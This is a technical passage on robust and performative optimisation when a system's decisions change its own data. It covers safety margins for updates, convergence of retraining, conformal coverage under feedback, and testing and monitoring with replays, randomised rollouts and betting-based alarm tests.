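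If no margins meet all the conditions, the team returns to its initial margins. The method assumes that these cautious values remain valid in every round, so returning to them would have let the routing service recover from a share of 0.86. The robots compute the quantiles by exchanging messages with their neighbours. If they stop early, the result can be too high but never too low, so limited communication can reduce efficiency but not safety.

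The guarantee holds for each class separately and for one update at a time. A builder who wants it to hold for all classes and updates at once has to divide the permitted failures among them. Cherenson and Panagou demonstrate the method on carrying a shared load, flying in formation around obstacles and tracking a target.

### Performative risk control

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar margin to control an average loss instead of coverage. The policy is a single threshold $\lambda$, such as a lender's cut-off, and a higher threshold means more caution. The risk $R(\lambda)$ is the average loss when the lender uses $\lambda$ and applicants have reacted to it.

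The procedure starts from a threshold with no loss, for example one at which the lender accepts nobody automatically. In each round, it draws $n$ cases under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$ and moves to the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\hat R_n(\lambda_{t-1},\lambda)+c+\tau(\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda)\ \le\ \alpha.$$

The first term is the average loss that $\lambda$ would have had on the current data, $c$ allows for sampling error, and the third term is the margin for applicants' reactions. If the limit $\alpha$ is 0.3, $c$ is 0.03 and $\tau$ is 1.4, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.85 requires a margin of $1.4 \times 0.15 = 0.21$ for reactions. The average loss on the current data at 0.85 can then be at most $0.3 - 0.03 - 0.21 = 0.06$.

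The procedure stops when the next step would be smaller than a set minimum. This minimum limits the number of rounds, so the procedure can divide the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among them from the start. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold in the sequence keeps the risk below $\alpha$, and the final threshold has a risk of at least $\alpha-\Delta\alpha$, where the user chooses $\Delta\alpha$. This lower bound prevents needless caution.

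The guarantee requires a continuous loss and a $\tau$ at least as large as the true sensitivity of the losses. A bound on the average change in losses is enough, because the method controls only an average. If there are too few data for the chosen $\Delta\alpha$, the procedure stays at the initial threshold.

Li and colleagues tested this on public credit data, simulating applicants who lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that gets them accepted. The loss counts people whom the lender accepts automatically and who then fall seriously behind on payments. The limit on this loss was 0.3, $\Delta\alpha$ was 0.082 and each round used 2,000 cases. The limit is generous. Li and colleagues had selected the sample so that about 43 per cent of applicants were bad risks, and the lender could accept about 70 per cent of these without exceeding the limit.

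The sensitivity was at most 1.38. In 1,000 repetitions with different data splits, almost none ended outside the permitted range when $\tau$ was 1 or 2. Failures exceeded the permitted 10 per cent only once $\tau$ fell below a value between 0.2 and 0.5. In this simulation, the proven bound was therefore about three to seven times as large as necessary.

The sampling allowance came from a normal approximation. With Hoeffding's inequality instead, the procedure would have needed just over 3,100 cases per round to move from its initial threshold, so 2,000 would not have been enough. Li and colleagues also describe sharper bounds that hold for finite samples.

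A second version limits the average of the worst 10 per cent of losses. Here $\tau$ must be at least ten times the sensitivity, because a change that affects a few people can fall entirely within that worst tenth. In this test, Li and colleagues kept the natural share of bad risks, 6.4 per cent, and used 10,000 cases per round. The sensitivity was at most 0.205, so the guarantee applies when $\tau$ is at least 2.05.

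Both tests assume that the lender learns how every sampled applicant would have behaved. To learn this in practice, the lender would have to lend to some applicants below the automatic standard, for instance after human review. Otherwise, it would face the missing outcomes that Valdrighi and colleagues describe.

### Where the sensitivity bound comes from

A bound derived from known dynamics is the most secure, but it can be too large to use because the constant $\beta_T$ can grow exponentially with the number of time steps. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives about 190, provided the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 apart. If they could meet, no finite bound would hold, because the direction in which the pedestrian steps aside changes abruptly at zero distance. Changing the car's speed by 0.01 throughout the run moves the car by at most 0.05, but the formula gives a margin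 of 1.9, more than twice the final radius in the experiment.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the constants from data. The system computes policies for a grid of radii, observes the resulting paths and uses the steepest slope between any two grid points as the estimate. If the probability that this estimate is too low is at most $\delta_\beta$, the confidence in each update falls from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta-\delta_\beta$.

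This approach has two weaknesses. Without noise, the slope between two tested points can never exceed the steepest true slope, so the estimate approaches the true value from below, and a builder should multiply it by a safety factor. The grid also has to include small radii, which the system cannot safely try in the real world before it knows the sensitivity. Testing them in a simulator avoids this danger, but the bound is then only as accurate as the simulated reactions.

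Sometimes the structure of the problem gives a usable bound. In the credit test, moving the threshold slightly changes the outcome only for applicants in a narrow band of predicted risk. Li and colleagues multiply the share of bad risks, 0.432, by the highest density of their predicted risks, 3.20, to get a bound of 1.38. The same argument works wherever a small change in a rule affects few people and the loss per person is limited. It fails if the change leads people outside the band to behave differently, for example when rejected applicants tell others how to improve their scores.

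When the evidence is weak, the builder should start with a high value for the sensitivity, because assuming twice the true value adds only a few rounds for the routing service, while assuming half of it breaks the promise at once. Small, staged changes in policy can later justify a lower value, at least within the range of policies the system has tried.

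## Retraining robustly until decisions and data agree

A large enough margin makes each update safe, but a long series of safe updates can still end at a poor decision. Many systems retrain without a margin, on the data their latest policy produced. Retraining leaves a decision unchanged only if that decision is the best response to the data it produces. Some systems never reach such a decision, and others reach one that performs poorly.

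### Stable points and performative optima

Let $R(\eta,\theta)$ be the worst-case average cost of decision $\theta$ when the data come from a system that uses decision $\eta$:

$$R(\eta,\theta)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P(\eta)}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)].$$

The ambiguity set $\mathcal P(\eta)$ surrounds the data distribution that $\eta$ brings about. A stable point $\theta_S$ minimises $R(\theta_S,\theta)$ over all $\theta$, so it is the best decision for the data it brings about. A performative optimum minimises $R(\theta,\theta)$, where each candidate is evaluated on the data it would bring about. Perdomo and colleagues defined both for a known distribution, and Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024) extend them to ambiguity sets in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*.

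Suppose a forecast $\theta$ influences the quantity it predicts, so that the data have mean $10+e\theta$. With squared loss, the best forecast for given data is their mean, so retraining sets $\theta_{t+1}=10+e\theta_t$. If $e=0.5$ and the first forecast is 0, retraining gives 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, approaching 20. At 20 the data also average 20, so the forecast is stable: retraining leaves it unchanged. If $e=1.2$, the retrained forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 and so on, growing without limit. A stable point still exists at −50, but retraining moves away from it.

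In this example the stable point is also the performative optimum, because no forecast can do better than being right on average, but the two do not coincide in general. In the earlier routing example, the road takes $20+25s$ minutes on average when a share $s$ of drivers use it, and the alternative takes 40. Suppose the service has dropped its promise and now minimises the average time over all drivers.

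When the service sends a share of 0.8 of drivers to the congestible road, both roads take 40 minutes. The service cannot gain by moving anyone given those travel times, so 0.8 is stable, but every driver takes as long as if the congestible road did not exist. The performative optimum is a share of 0.4, at which the congestible road takes 30 minutes and the average over all drivers is 36 minutes.

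Retraining does not even reach the stable point. Starting from a share of 0.1, the service sends everyone onto the road, as before. The road is then slower than the alternative, so the service sends nobody. It then measures 20 minutes on the empty road and sends everyone again.

### When a wider set stabilises retraining

Widening the uncertainty set does not stop the forecast from diverging. If the set is a symmetric interval around the data mean $m$, from $m-r$ to $m+r$, the forecast with the smallest worst-case squared error is $m$ for every $r$. A larger $r$ raises that error, but retraining still gives 10, 22, 36.4 as before. The same holds for a ball in the Wasserstein distance of order 2.

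An ordinary Wasserstein ball does not help the routing service either. A radius of 5 minutes adds 5 minutes to the worst-case average travel time on the road, whatever share of drivers the service sends there. The service still compares a single number with 40 and sends everyone or no one.

Retraining settles if the uncertainty set penalises large shares increasingly heavily. At share $s$, the average time over all drivers has the form $As^2+(T-40)s+40$, where $T$ is the measured time on the road and the data from a single share suggest $A=0$. Jia and colleagues study a Wasserstein ball in which the adversary can change the coefficients of such a quadratic cost, including $A$. A radius of $\tau$ then adds $\tau(s^2+1)$ to the cost, and the best share becomes $(40-T)/(2\tau)$ instead of zero or one. With $\tau=25$, the service moves from a share of 0.1 to 0.35, 0.225 and 0.288, and settles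 at 0.267. The true average there is 36.4 minutes, close to the optimum of 36.

### Repeated robust risk minimisation

Jia and colleagues call the general procedure repeated robust risk minimisation. It places the ambiguity set around the data from the current decision, solves the robust problem in full, and deploys the solution:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}R(\theta_t,\theta).$$

The uncertainty set stays fixed within each round, so each round is an ordinary robust problem, which is a convex program for many losses. If the set changed with each candidate decision, the problem would often require mixed-integer programming.

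Their convergence theorem assumes that the robust cost equals the ordinary average cost plus a penalty on $\theta$, as in the routing example. It uses four constants.

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data distribution in Wasserstein distance.
- $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss in $\theta$ changes with the outcome and with $\theta$.
- $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, meaning that the loss curves upwards in $\theta$ at least as much as $\gamma\theta^2/2$.
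- $\rho$ is the strong convexity of the penalty.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/(\gamma+\rho)$. This is because changing the decision shifts the slope of the cost by at most $\varepsilon\beta$ times the size of the change, and the minimum moves by at most that shift divided by the curvature $\gamma+\rho$. Retraining therefore converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon<(\gamma+\rho)/\beta$. Without the penalty, the condition is $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$.

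For the routing service, $\varepsilon=25$, $\beta=1$, $\gamma=0$ and $\rho=2\tau$, so the theorem requires a radius above 12.5. At a radius of 25, each round halves the distance, as in the numbers above.

Retraining can converge to a stable point that is a poor forecast. When $e=1.2$, adding a penalty of $\theta^2/2$ to the squared loss stabilises the forecast, because each round now multiplies the gap by 0.8. The forecast settles at 33.3, where the data average 50. Its error is therefore 16.7, whereas a constant forecast of 0 would have had an error of only 10.

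Jia and colleagues also bound how much worse the robust stable point can be than the robust optimum. If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit of outcome, the difference in robust cost is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon^2L_z^2}{\gamma+\rho}.$$

In the routing example with $\tau=25$, the bound allows a difference of up to 25 minutes, while the actual difference is 0.2 minutes. The bound falls with the square of the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, so it is useful mainly when $\varepsilon$ is small.

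The experiment simulates strategic classification, described earlier, in which applicants deliberately react to a linear model. The model is a logistic regression on public credit data, and applicants shift features such as the number of open credit lines by $-\varepsilon\theta$. The robust version converged faster than the ordinary one, though it too diverged when $\varepsilon$ was very large. Jia and colleagues also trained both versions on 200 cases for 50 rounds and tested them on about 3,600 others, repeating this 50 times. The robust version had a consistent advantage when applicants reacted strongly, but little advantage when they reacted weakly.

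The robust problem in this test is logistic regression with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, a standard remedy for overfitting. The penalty appears because the ambiguity set lets the adversary add quadratic terms that the lender's model does not contain. A Wasserstein ball that moved only the applicants' features would instead add a penalty proportional to the size of the weights, which is not strongly convex. The experiment therefore supports penalising large weights, whether or not the builder derives the penalty from an ambiguity set.

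### Retraining on adversarial data points

Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, replace the limit on the adversary's transport with a price. The adversary may move a data point $\xi$ to any other point $\zeta$ but pays $\lambda$ times the squared distance, which gives the robust loss

$$f(\theta,\xi)=\max_{\zeta}\left[\ell(\theta,\zeta)-\lambda\|\xi-\zeta\|^2\right].$$

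A high price corresponds to a small ambiguity set. The price may also depend on $\theta$. Each round has three steps.

1. Deploy the current model and collect data.
2. For each data point, find the point $\zeta$ that maximises the expression in brackets under the current model.
3. Update the model on these adversarial points.

The two algorithms differ in their final stage. Repeated risk minimisation finds the best model for the adversarial points, while repeated gradient descent takes a single step towards that model. Repeated gradient descent therefore suits models that need a lot of computation to fit.

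For the forecast with squared loss and a constant price, the adversary moves each data point away from the current forecast by $1/(\lambda-1)$ of its distance. With $\lambda=5$ and $e=0.5$, repeated risk minimisation gives 12.5, 17.2 and 18.9, faster than the 10, 15 and 17.5 of ordinary retraining. In general each round multiplies the gap to the stable point by

$$e+\frac{e-1}{\lambda-1}.$$

With $e=1.2$ and $\lambda=5$, the factor is 1.25, so robust retraining diverges faster than ordinary retraining. Even without feedback ($e=0$), a $\lambda$ between 1 and 2 makes the forecast swing back and forth with growing errors, because the adversarial points respond to the old forecast and the new forecast overshoots.

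The convergence theorems of Wang and colleagues require a smooth and strongly convex loss, a limit on sensitivity, and a penalty large enough that the adversary's problem has a single peak. When the loss curves upwards in the data, as squared loss does, the last condition rules out large ambiguity sets. In the example with $\lambda=5$, the theorems guarantee that repeated risk minimisation converges for $e$ below 0.6 and that gradient descent with small enough steps converges for $e$ below 0.8. Repeated risk minimisation actually converges for $e$ up to a limit of 1, the same as without robustness. If the system finds the adversarial points only approximately, the model ends up at a distance from the stable point proportional to the error. Wang and colleagues also bound the distance between the stable point and the optimum by $2\varepsilon L/\gamma$ and the difference in objective value by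 $2(\varepsilon L)^2/\gamma$, where $L$ limits how fast the robust loss changes with the data and $\gamma$ is now the strong convexity that remains after allowing for a variable penalty.

Both papers assume that deploying the same model twice produces the same data set, since their sensitivity condition applies to the sample itself. A real system draws a new sample each time, so its decisions keep fluctuating around the stable point. The theorems don't bound the size of these fluctuations.

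Wang and colleagues tested their algorithms on the same public credit data, with three features that applicants can change. Repeated risk minimisation converged within 20 rounds at all four sensitivities they tried, from 1 to 100. It needed two rounds at a sensitivity of 1, and at higher values the weights oscillated before settling. Gradient descent was slower, and at a sensitivity of 100 its weights kept oscillating within a region. On held-out cases after applicants had reacted, the robust method was more accurate than ordinary retraining at every positive sensitivity tested, but less accurate at zero sensitivity.

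### Aiming for the optimum with an uncertain distribution map

A stable point can be as wasteful as the share of 0.8, so Xue and Sun aim for the performative optimum instead. To find it, a system must predict the data that each candidate decision would produce. This requires a model of the distribution map, which will be wrong to some degree.

Xue and Sun therefore put an ambiguity set around the distribution predicted for each decision $\theta$. The set contains all distributions within a radius $\rho$ of the prediction, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The robust optimum is the decision with the lowest worst-case average cost over its own set. The computed cost is again a valid bound if the true distribution lies in the set for the chosen decision.

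Suppose the routing service has underestimated congestion and believes that the road takes $21.25+12.5s$ minutes, which fits its data at a share of 0.1. It computes an optimal share of 0.75. The road then takes 38.75 minutes and the average over all drivers is 39.1. If the service instead allows the road to take 6 minutes longer than predicted at any share, it chooses 0.51 and guarantees an average of at most 36.8 minutes. The true average is 36.3. (For normally distributed times with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a radius of 4.5 gives this allowance.)

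For a fixed decision, duality reduces the search for the worst distribution to a search over a single number $\mu$:

$$\max_{P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]=\min_{\mu\ge0}\left\{\mu\ln\mathbb E_{\mathcal D(\theta)}\!\left[e^{\ell(\theta,Z)/\mu}\right]+\mu\rho\right\}.$$

The algorithm alternates between improving $\theta$ and improving $\mu$. The step for $\theta$ is an ordinary search for a performative optimum with an exponential loss, which gives large losses extra weight, so any existing method for that problem will do.

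In one credit experiment, the strength of applicants' reactions was set to 0.5 in the model, while the true strength varied around this value. The robust optimum performed more evenly across the true strengths than the ordinary one, and its advantage in the worst case grew with the range of possible errors. In another experiment, the lender knew how applicants would change two features but wrongly treated seven others as fixed. A robust version did better than the ordinary optimum when the error in the lender's model was moderate or large, but worse when the model was right.

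Again, the builder cannot choose the radius from the old data alone. Xue and Sun suggest listing the distribution maps to which the system should be robust and choosing the smallest radius that covers them at the resulting decision. A Kullback–Leibler set also excludes any outcome to which the model assigns zero probability, so if the service had predicted trip times by reusing its old records, no radius would have covered a 45-minute trip.

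### When people react slowly

All these methods assume that the data fully reflect the current decision at retraining. If people adapt gradually, the system retrains on a mixture of reactions to its present and past decisions. Suppose the data mean closes only a tenth of the gap to $10+e\theta$ in each round. With $e=0.5$, retraining still converges to 20, but the remaining distance shrinks by only 5 per cent per round. With $e=1.2$, the mean rises from 10 to 11.2 and then to 12.4. It still grows without limit, but for a long time the growth looks like ordinary drift.

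He and colleagues review earlier work in which retraining converges to a stable point even though the population adjusts slowly. Their own algorithm searches for the decision that performs best once the population has settled. Each update adapts the decision to the latest data and accounts for how the decision will shift future data. Accounting for this shift requires an estimate of how strongly the settled distribution responds to the decision, which the system can learn in some settings. For costs that may have several local minima, they prove that the expected squared slope of the cost falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, the usual rate for problems without feedback.

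### Coverage at the stable point

A system that retrains until its model is stable needs uncertainty sets that are valid at that stable model. Mahrous and Di Pietro study when conformal calibration can provide them. Let $L$ be the sensitivity of the data distribution to the deployed model, measured in total variation distance. If the system stops at a model within distance $d$ of the stable one and calibrates on fresh data collected under the model where it stopped, its sets cover outcomes at the stable model with probability at least $1-\alpha-Ld$. With $L=0.5$ and $d=0.02$, the guaranteed coverage is one percentage point below $1-\alpha$. The result follows from the coverage-loss inequality for a change of policy.

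They prove that if $L$ is 1 or more, no procedure with finite data can guarantee both coverage at the stable point and an informative set in every environment of that sensitivity. The paper's abstract states this only for $L>1$, but the theorem includes $L=1$, and the proof's example has $L=1$.

The example has two environments with a yes-or-no outcome. The model's parameter $\theta$ is its predicted probability of a yes. In the first environment, the true probability is slightly higher than predicted, $\theta+\delta$, up to a limit of $1-\delta$. In the second, it is slightly lower, $\theta-\delta$, down to a limit of $\delta$. Each retraining raises the prediction a little in the first environment until it is stable at $1-\delta$, and lowers it in the second until it is stable at $\delta$. At these stable points, nearly every outcome is a yes in the first environment and a no in the second,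 so the only informative set with enough coverage is {yes} in the first and {no} in the second.

To choose correctly, the system must tell the environments apart, but at any prediction their probabilities differ by at most $2\delta$. With 1,000 observations and $\delta=0.0005$, the difference is 0.001, while the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.016 at a prediction of one half. For any amount of data, a small enough $\delta$ hides the difference. The system must then either risk the wrong answer or return the set {yes, no}, which is always right but gives the user no information. In a simulation of this pair with 5,000 or more observations and a correspondingly small $\delta$, the paper's algorithm returned {yes, no} more than 99.7 per cent of the time.

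The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every environment with $L\ge1$, but many of these environments are harmless. Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.6 for predictions up to 0.4, rises linearly to 0.95 at 0.5 and stays there. The sensitivity is 3.5, but retraining from any starting point still reaches 0.95 within two rounds, and the set {yes} then covers 95 per cent of outcomes.

The threshold also depends on units. A lender who measures the credit cut-off on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 divides $L$ by 100 without changing the applicants. In the proof, $\theta$ is a probability and retraining sets it to the observed frequency, so $L$ is also the largest factor by which retraining can multiply a gap between two models. That factor is what a builder should estimate and compare with 1.

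### What feedback costs in data

When $L$ is below 1, valid and informative sets are possible but need more data. In the forecasting example, the stable point is $10/(1-e)$, so feedback multiplies any error in the base value of 10 by $1/(1-e)$. If the base value is really 11, the stable point moves from 20 to 22 when $e=0.5$, and from 100 to 110 when $e=0.9$.

Mahrous and Di Pietro use two environments that differ by such a small shift to prove that, in the worst case, the shortfall in coverage after $n$ observations is at least of order

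$$\frac{1}{(1-L)\sqrt n}.$$

Keeping the shortfall fixed therefore takes on the order of $1/(1-L)^2$ times as much data as it would without feedback, or about 4 times as much at $L=0.5$, 11 times at $L=0.7$ and 100 times at $L=0.9$.

One of their algorithms reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is smooth and has similar curvature in all directions. It retrains on fresh data for several rounds, discards the early models and averages the later ones to reduce sampling noise. It then deploys the averaged model and calibrates on new data collected under it. A second algorithm, for a finite list of models, needs fewer assumptions about the loss but up to $1/(1-L)^3$ times as much data, because it uses only the last model. With 10,000 observations, it uses 14 rounds of retraining at $L=0.5$ and 88 at $L=0.9$, where each round has about 110 observations.

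In simulations with normally distributed outcomes, the number of observations needed to bring the shortfall below two percentage points was about $107/(1-L)^2+97$. This number grows with feedback as predicted, but the constant term makes the relative increase smaller at moderate feedback. The formula gives about 200 observations without feedback and 525 at $L=0.5$, or 2.6 times as many. In a credit-scoring test with simulated reactions, sets calibrated on the old data fell well below their 90 per cent target as applicants reacted more strongly. Retraining with fresh calibration kept the sets close to the target, but the intervals were much wider when reactions were strong.

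### Coverage on the way there

Coverage at the stable point does not guarantee coverage in earlier rounds. Suppose outcomes always lie within 1 of their mean, $10+0.5\theta$, and the system puts an interval of radius 1 around each forecast, which fitted the previous data exactly. If outcomes are uniformly distributed over their range, coverage changes from round to round as follows.

| Forecast in use | Outcomes it brings about | Coverage |
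|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 to 16 | 0% |
| 15 | 16.5 to 18.5 | 0% |
| 17.5 | 17.75 to 19.75 | 37.5% |
| 18.75 | 18.4 to 20.4 | 69% |
| 20 | 19 to 21 | 100% |

A system that must be safe in every round needs the margins for changes of policy as well.

A builder can also stop retraining early and recalibrate on fresh data from the deployed model. The new sets then have valid coverage for that model's own outcomes at any value of $L$, even if the model is not stable. This works as long as the sets only inform people and do not change what the system does. In robust optimisation, a new set usually changes the decision, so the calibration is out of date again.

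### Sets that depend on the decision

If the builder knows how a decision changes the possible outcomes, the optimiser can take this into account directly. The uncertainty set becomes a function of the decision:

$$\min_{x\in X}\ \max_{z\in U(x)}\ \ell(x,z).$$

If the routing service had known that trips take between $18+25s$ and $22+25s$ minutes, it could have included this range in the optimisation problem and found in a single step that 0.48 is the largest share that keeps its 34-minute promise.

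Such a set also lets a planner pay to reduce uncertainty. Suppose the driver's road A takes between 20 and 50 minutes, road B takes at most 40, and reserving a lane on A costs the equivalent of 4 minutes but cuts its longest trip to 34. The worst case on A, including the cost of the lane, is then 38 minutes, so the driver reserves the lane and takes A. With a fixed set, the lane would add its cost without lowering the worst case, so the optimiser would never choose it. According to Jia and colleagues, Nohadani and Sharma (2018) were the first to study decision-dependent sets in general, and they showed the benefit on a shortest-path problem. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a builder may have to give up fast exact solutions. Jia and colleagues describe further uses in planning oil fields, staffing hospitals with nurses and choosing sites for facilities.

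### Optimisers that influence people

The uncertain quantity is often what people will do, and making people more predictable can harm them in a way that making a road more predictable does not. Suppose a video service maximises its worst-case viewing time. A varied programme keeps people watching for 10 to 60 minutes. A narrow one gradually accustoms them to more of the same, and they watch for 25 to 35. With a decision-dependent set, the robust choice is the narrow programme, because making the audience more predictable raises the worst case from 10 minutes to 25. The service's objective is therefore improved by narrowing people's tastes, even though nobody specified that as a goal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raise this kind of worry about learning systems that can improve their measured performance by changing the people they deal with.

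A political party example from He and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate serving people from changing them. The party wants to maximise the product of its position $q$, between −1 and 1, and voters' average opinion. In a one-dimensional version of one of their models, suppose opinion starts at −0.1 and settles at $0.7\times(-0.1)+0.3q$. At $q=-1$, opinion settles at −0.37 and the party scores 0.37, of which 0.30 comes from the party's own influence on opinion.

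A party that ignores its influence still moves voters, however. If it starts at $q=1$ and follows the polls, it finds that opinion has shifted from −0.1 to 0.23, a move of 0.33. This appears to confirm its position, so it stays there. A party that anticipates its influence would choose $q=-1$, score higher and move voters slightly less, by 0.27. The routing service also does better for its drivers by anticipating congestion, since the best share gives them an average of 36 minutes instead of the 40 at the stable point.

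Plain retraining has the advantage that each round takes the data as given, so the calculation does not reward a decision for changing the data. The builder can reintroduce that reward by comparing several versions of the system and keeping the one with the best results after deployment, because a version may do well by making people easier to predict.

Wang and colleagues report that their robust classifier became more accurate after deployment as applicants reacted more strongly. They explain that the classifier pushed applicants' behaviour into a form that is easier to classify. This does not fit their simulation well, because every simulated applicant shifts by the same amount, and moving all points together cannot make two groups easier to separate with a straight boundary. The gain may instead come from where the boundary happened to lie. But if real applicants did react as Wang and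 colleagues describe, choosing the classifier by its accuracy after deployment would favour the one that changed their behaviour most.

A builder can keep the safety benefit of a decision-dependent set and remove most of this incentive. The set can widen or shrink with the decision for road conditions, machines and other things that the system may legitimately influence. For people's behaviour, the optimiser can use the union of the decision-dependent set and a fixed baseline set. A decision that makes behaviour more dangerous then still has a worse worst case, but making people more predictable brings no improvement over the baseline. In the video example, both programmes would have a worst case of 10 minutes, so the service would have to choose between them on other grounds. The drawback is extra caution, because the optimiser also ignores the benefit of changes that people would welcome,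 such as driving more carefully.

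## Testing and monitoring a system that updates its own set

The guarantees for updated sets depend on assumptions about where the data comes from, how it drifts and how sensitive it is to the system's decisions. A builder can check some of these assumptions before release. Others can fail only once the policy changes, so the builder has to release the system in small steps and keep measuring for as long as it runs.

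### Replaying the logs

A replay runs the new system on old records in date order. On each simulated day, the system builds its set from the data then available, solves the problem and receives the recorded outcome. The developer counts outcomes that fall outside the set and constraints that are broken, and checks for empty sets, absurd radii and slow solves. The records should include the worst periods on file, because good results on ordinary days are a poor guide to performance in those periods.

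California's power grid shows what such a check can find. Since February 2023, its operator, the California ISO, has sized some of its reserves with upper and lower bounds on the error in forecasts of net load, which is demand minus wind and solar output. A regression on the last 180 days supplies the bounds. Jeong (2023), in *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty*, rebuilt the method for the operator's market monitoring department and found several faults:

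- The data used to select the method before release were wrong, because someone had subtracted the forecast for the wrong interval.
- One regression used information that it should not have had.
- Without caps, the bounds ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 megawatts, while the average requirement was about 1,400.
- Each bound depended on the most extreme 2.5 per cent of 205 weekend or 514 weekday observations, which is about 5 or 13 data points.

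A replay cannot reveal a shift that the new policy would cause, because the old policy produced all the recorded outcomes. If the routing service replays its records from when it sent a tenth of drivers down the congestible road, a policy that sends everyone down it appears to meet the promised travel time, although the real trips would take at least 43 minutes. Testers can still use the replay to count how often the new system's decisions differ from the recorded ones. Where they differ and the decision could affect the outcome, the record is not evidence about the new policy.

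### Simulating the reaction

A closed-loop simulation replaces the recorded outcomes with a model of how outcomes depend on each decision. Many such models fit the old records equally well, so the builder should run the system against a range of them.

Suppose the routing service assumes a sensitivity of 25 minutes per unit of share and adds the safety margin described earlier. It starts with a tenth of drivers and a slowest trip of 24.5 minutes, and has promised that the slowest trip will take at most 34 minutes. The table shows the slowest trip in simulations with different true sensitivities, with and without a cap on how much the share may rise per update.

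| True sensitivity | No cap | Share rises by at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | just under 34 | just under 34 |
| 25 | 34 | 34 |
| 30 | 35.9 | 34.1 |
| 50 | 43.5 | 34.5 |

If the assumption is right or too high, the cap only slows the service down. If the true sensitivity is 50, the cap reduces the worst delay beyond the promised time from 9.5 minutes to half a minute, because the service takes only a small step before measuring again. The builder should also simulate a road that jams suddenly and drivers who react slowly, since a cap protects less when the effect of one step appears only after the next.

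The simulation should also include the monitoring. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated six ways to monitor a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. They combined three definitions of acceptable performance with two sources of data, one in which clinicians chose the treatment and one in which patients received it at random. The procedures performed differently, so a builder should find out in advance how often the monitoring raises false alarms and how long it takes to detect a real fault.

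### Releasing the policy in small randomised steps

A trial at release measures the sensitivity that the simulations had to assume. Each morning, the routing service could choose at random between a share of 0.1 and a share of 0.2. After 50 days at each share, with noise uniformly distributed between −2 and +2 minutes, the estimated sensitivity has a standard error of 2.3. If the estimate is 25, its one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is about 29, and setting the margin with this limit permits a share of 0.43. Halving the difference between the tested shares would require four times as many days for the same precision.

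The service has to randomise days instead of drivers. Drivers on the road on the same day all meet the same congestion, so comparing them gives no information about the effect of the share. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) describes the same problem in online marketplaces, where ordinary randomised trials are biased because participants affect one another. The paper corrects for this bias when the platform matches supply and demand with a linear program, because the platform then knows how one match displaces another.

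In some markets, randomising individuals can still reveal a sensitivity. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) proposes randomly raising or lowering each participant's price slightly, and shows that these changes do not meaningfully shift the overall balance of supply and demand because they average to zero. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) adds small price changes to an ordinary randomised trial to estimate the treatment's indirect effects on the whole market. This method requires that participants affect one another only through prices.

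Small trials can miss slow reactions. If travel times move only a tenth of the remaining distance to their new level each day, the trial with daily changes would give a sensitivity of about 2.5, a tenth of its true value. Randomising four-week blocks and using only the last week of each would give an estimate of about 23, but collecting the same number of useful observations would take far longer.

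Some effects of a change appear only when it is large. To delay flexible computing jobs until electricity is cleaner, Google sets hourly capacity limits a day ahead for each cluster of machines in its data centres. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned each cluster, each day, to have its load shifted or not. Over two months, power use in the hours with the dirtiest electricity fell by 1 to 2 per cent. When Google allowed larger and longer cuts, the total daily amount of flexible computing in the affected clusters fell slightly. Radovanović and colleagues suggest that some jobs could not wait and others moved to different clusters. The optimiser's assumption that each cluster's daily total would stay the same no longer held. A system that has passed a trial with small changes therefore needs another trial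 before it makes larger ones.

### Counting misses with a test that anyone may read at any time

Suppose a system is designed to miss on at most 10 per cent of days and misses on 18 of its first 100. If the true rate is 10 per cent and the days are independent, the probability of 18 or more misses is about 1 per cent. This is strong evidence of a fault if the builder planned a single test after 100 days. The evidence is weaker if someone checked every day and stopped when the record looked bad, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

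A betting test allows daily checks. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and bets each day that the miss rate is 20 per cent. A miss is twice as probable at 20 per cent as at 10, so it multiplies the score by 0.2/0.1 = 2. A hit multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. After 18 misses and 82 hits, the score is

$$2^{18}\times\left(\frac{8}{9}\right)^{82}\approx 16.8.$$

Setting the alarm threshold at 20 keeps the probability of a false alarm over the system's whole life to at most 5 per cent.

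1. If the system keeps its promise, the chance of a miss is at most 10 per cent each day, given everything that has happened so far. The average daily factor is then at most 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair or unfavourable and the average score never exceeds 1.
2. Let the monitor stop betting as soon as the score reaches 20. The average score is still at most 1, because stopping a fair game does not make it profitable.
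3. If the score reaches 20 with probability $q$, these cases alone contribute at least $20q$ to the average. So $20q\le 1$, and $q$ is at most 5 per cent.

This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) sets out the modern theory. The score summarises all the evidence so far, and the monitor can keep collecting more. In the example, a miss on day 101 would double the score to 33.5 and set off the alarm. The order of the misses matters too. If all 18 had occurred in the first 60 days, the score would have reached about 1,860 by day 60.

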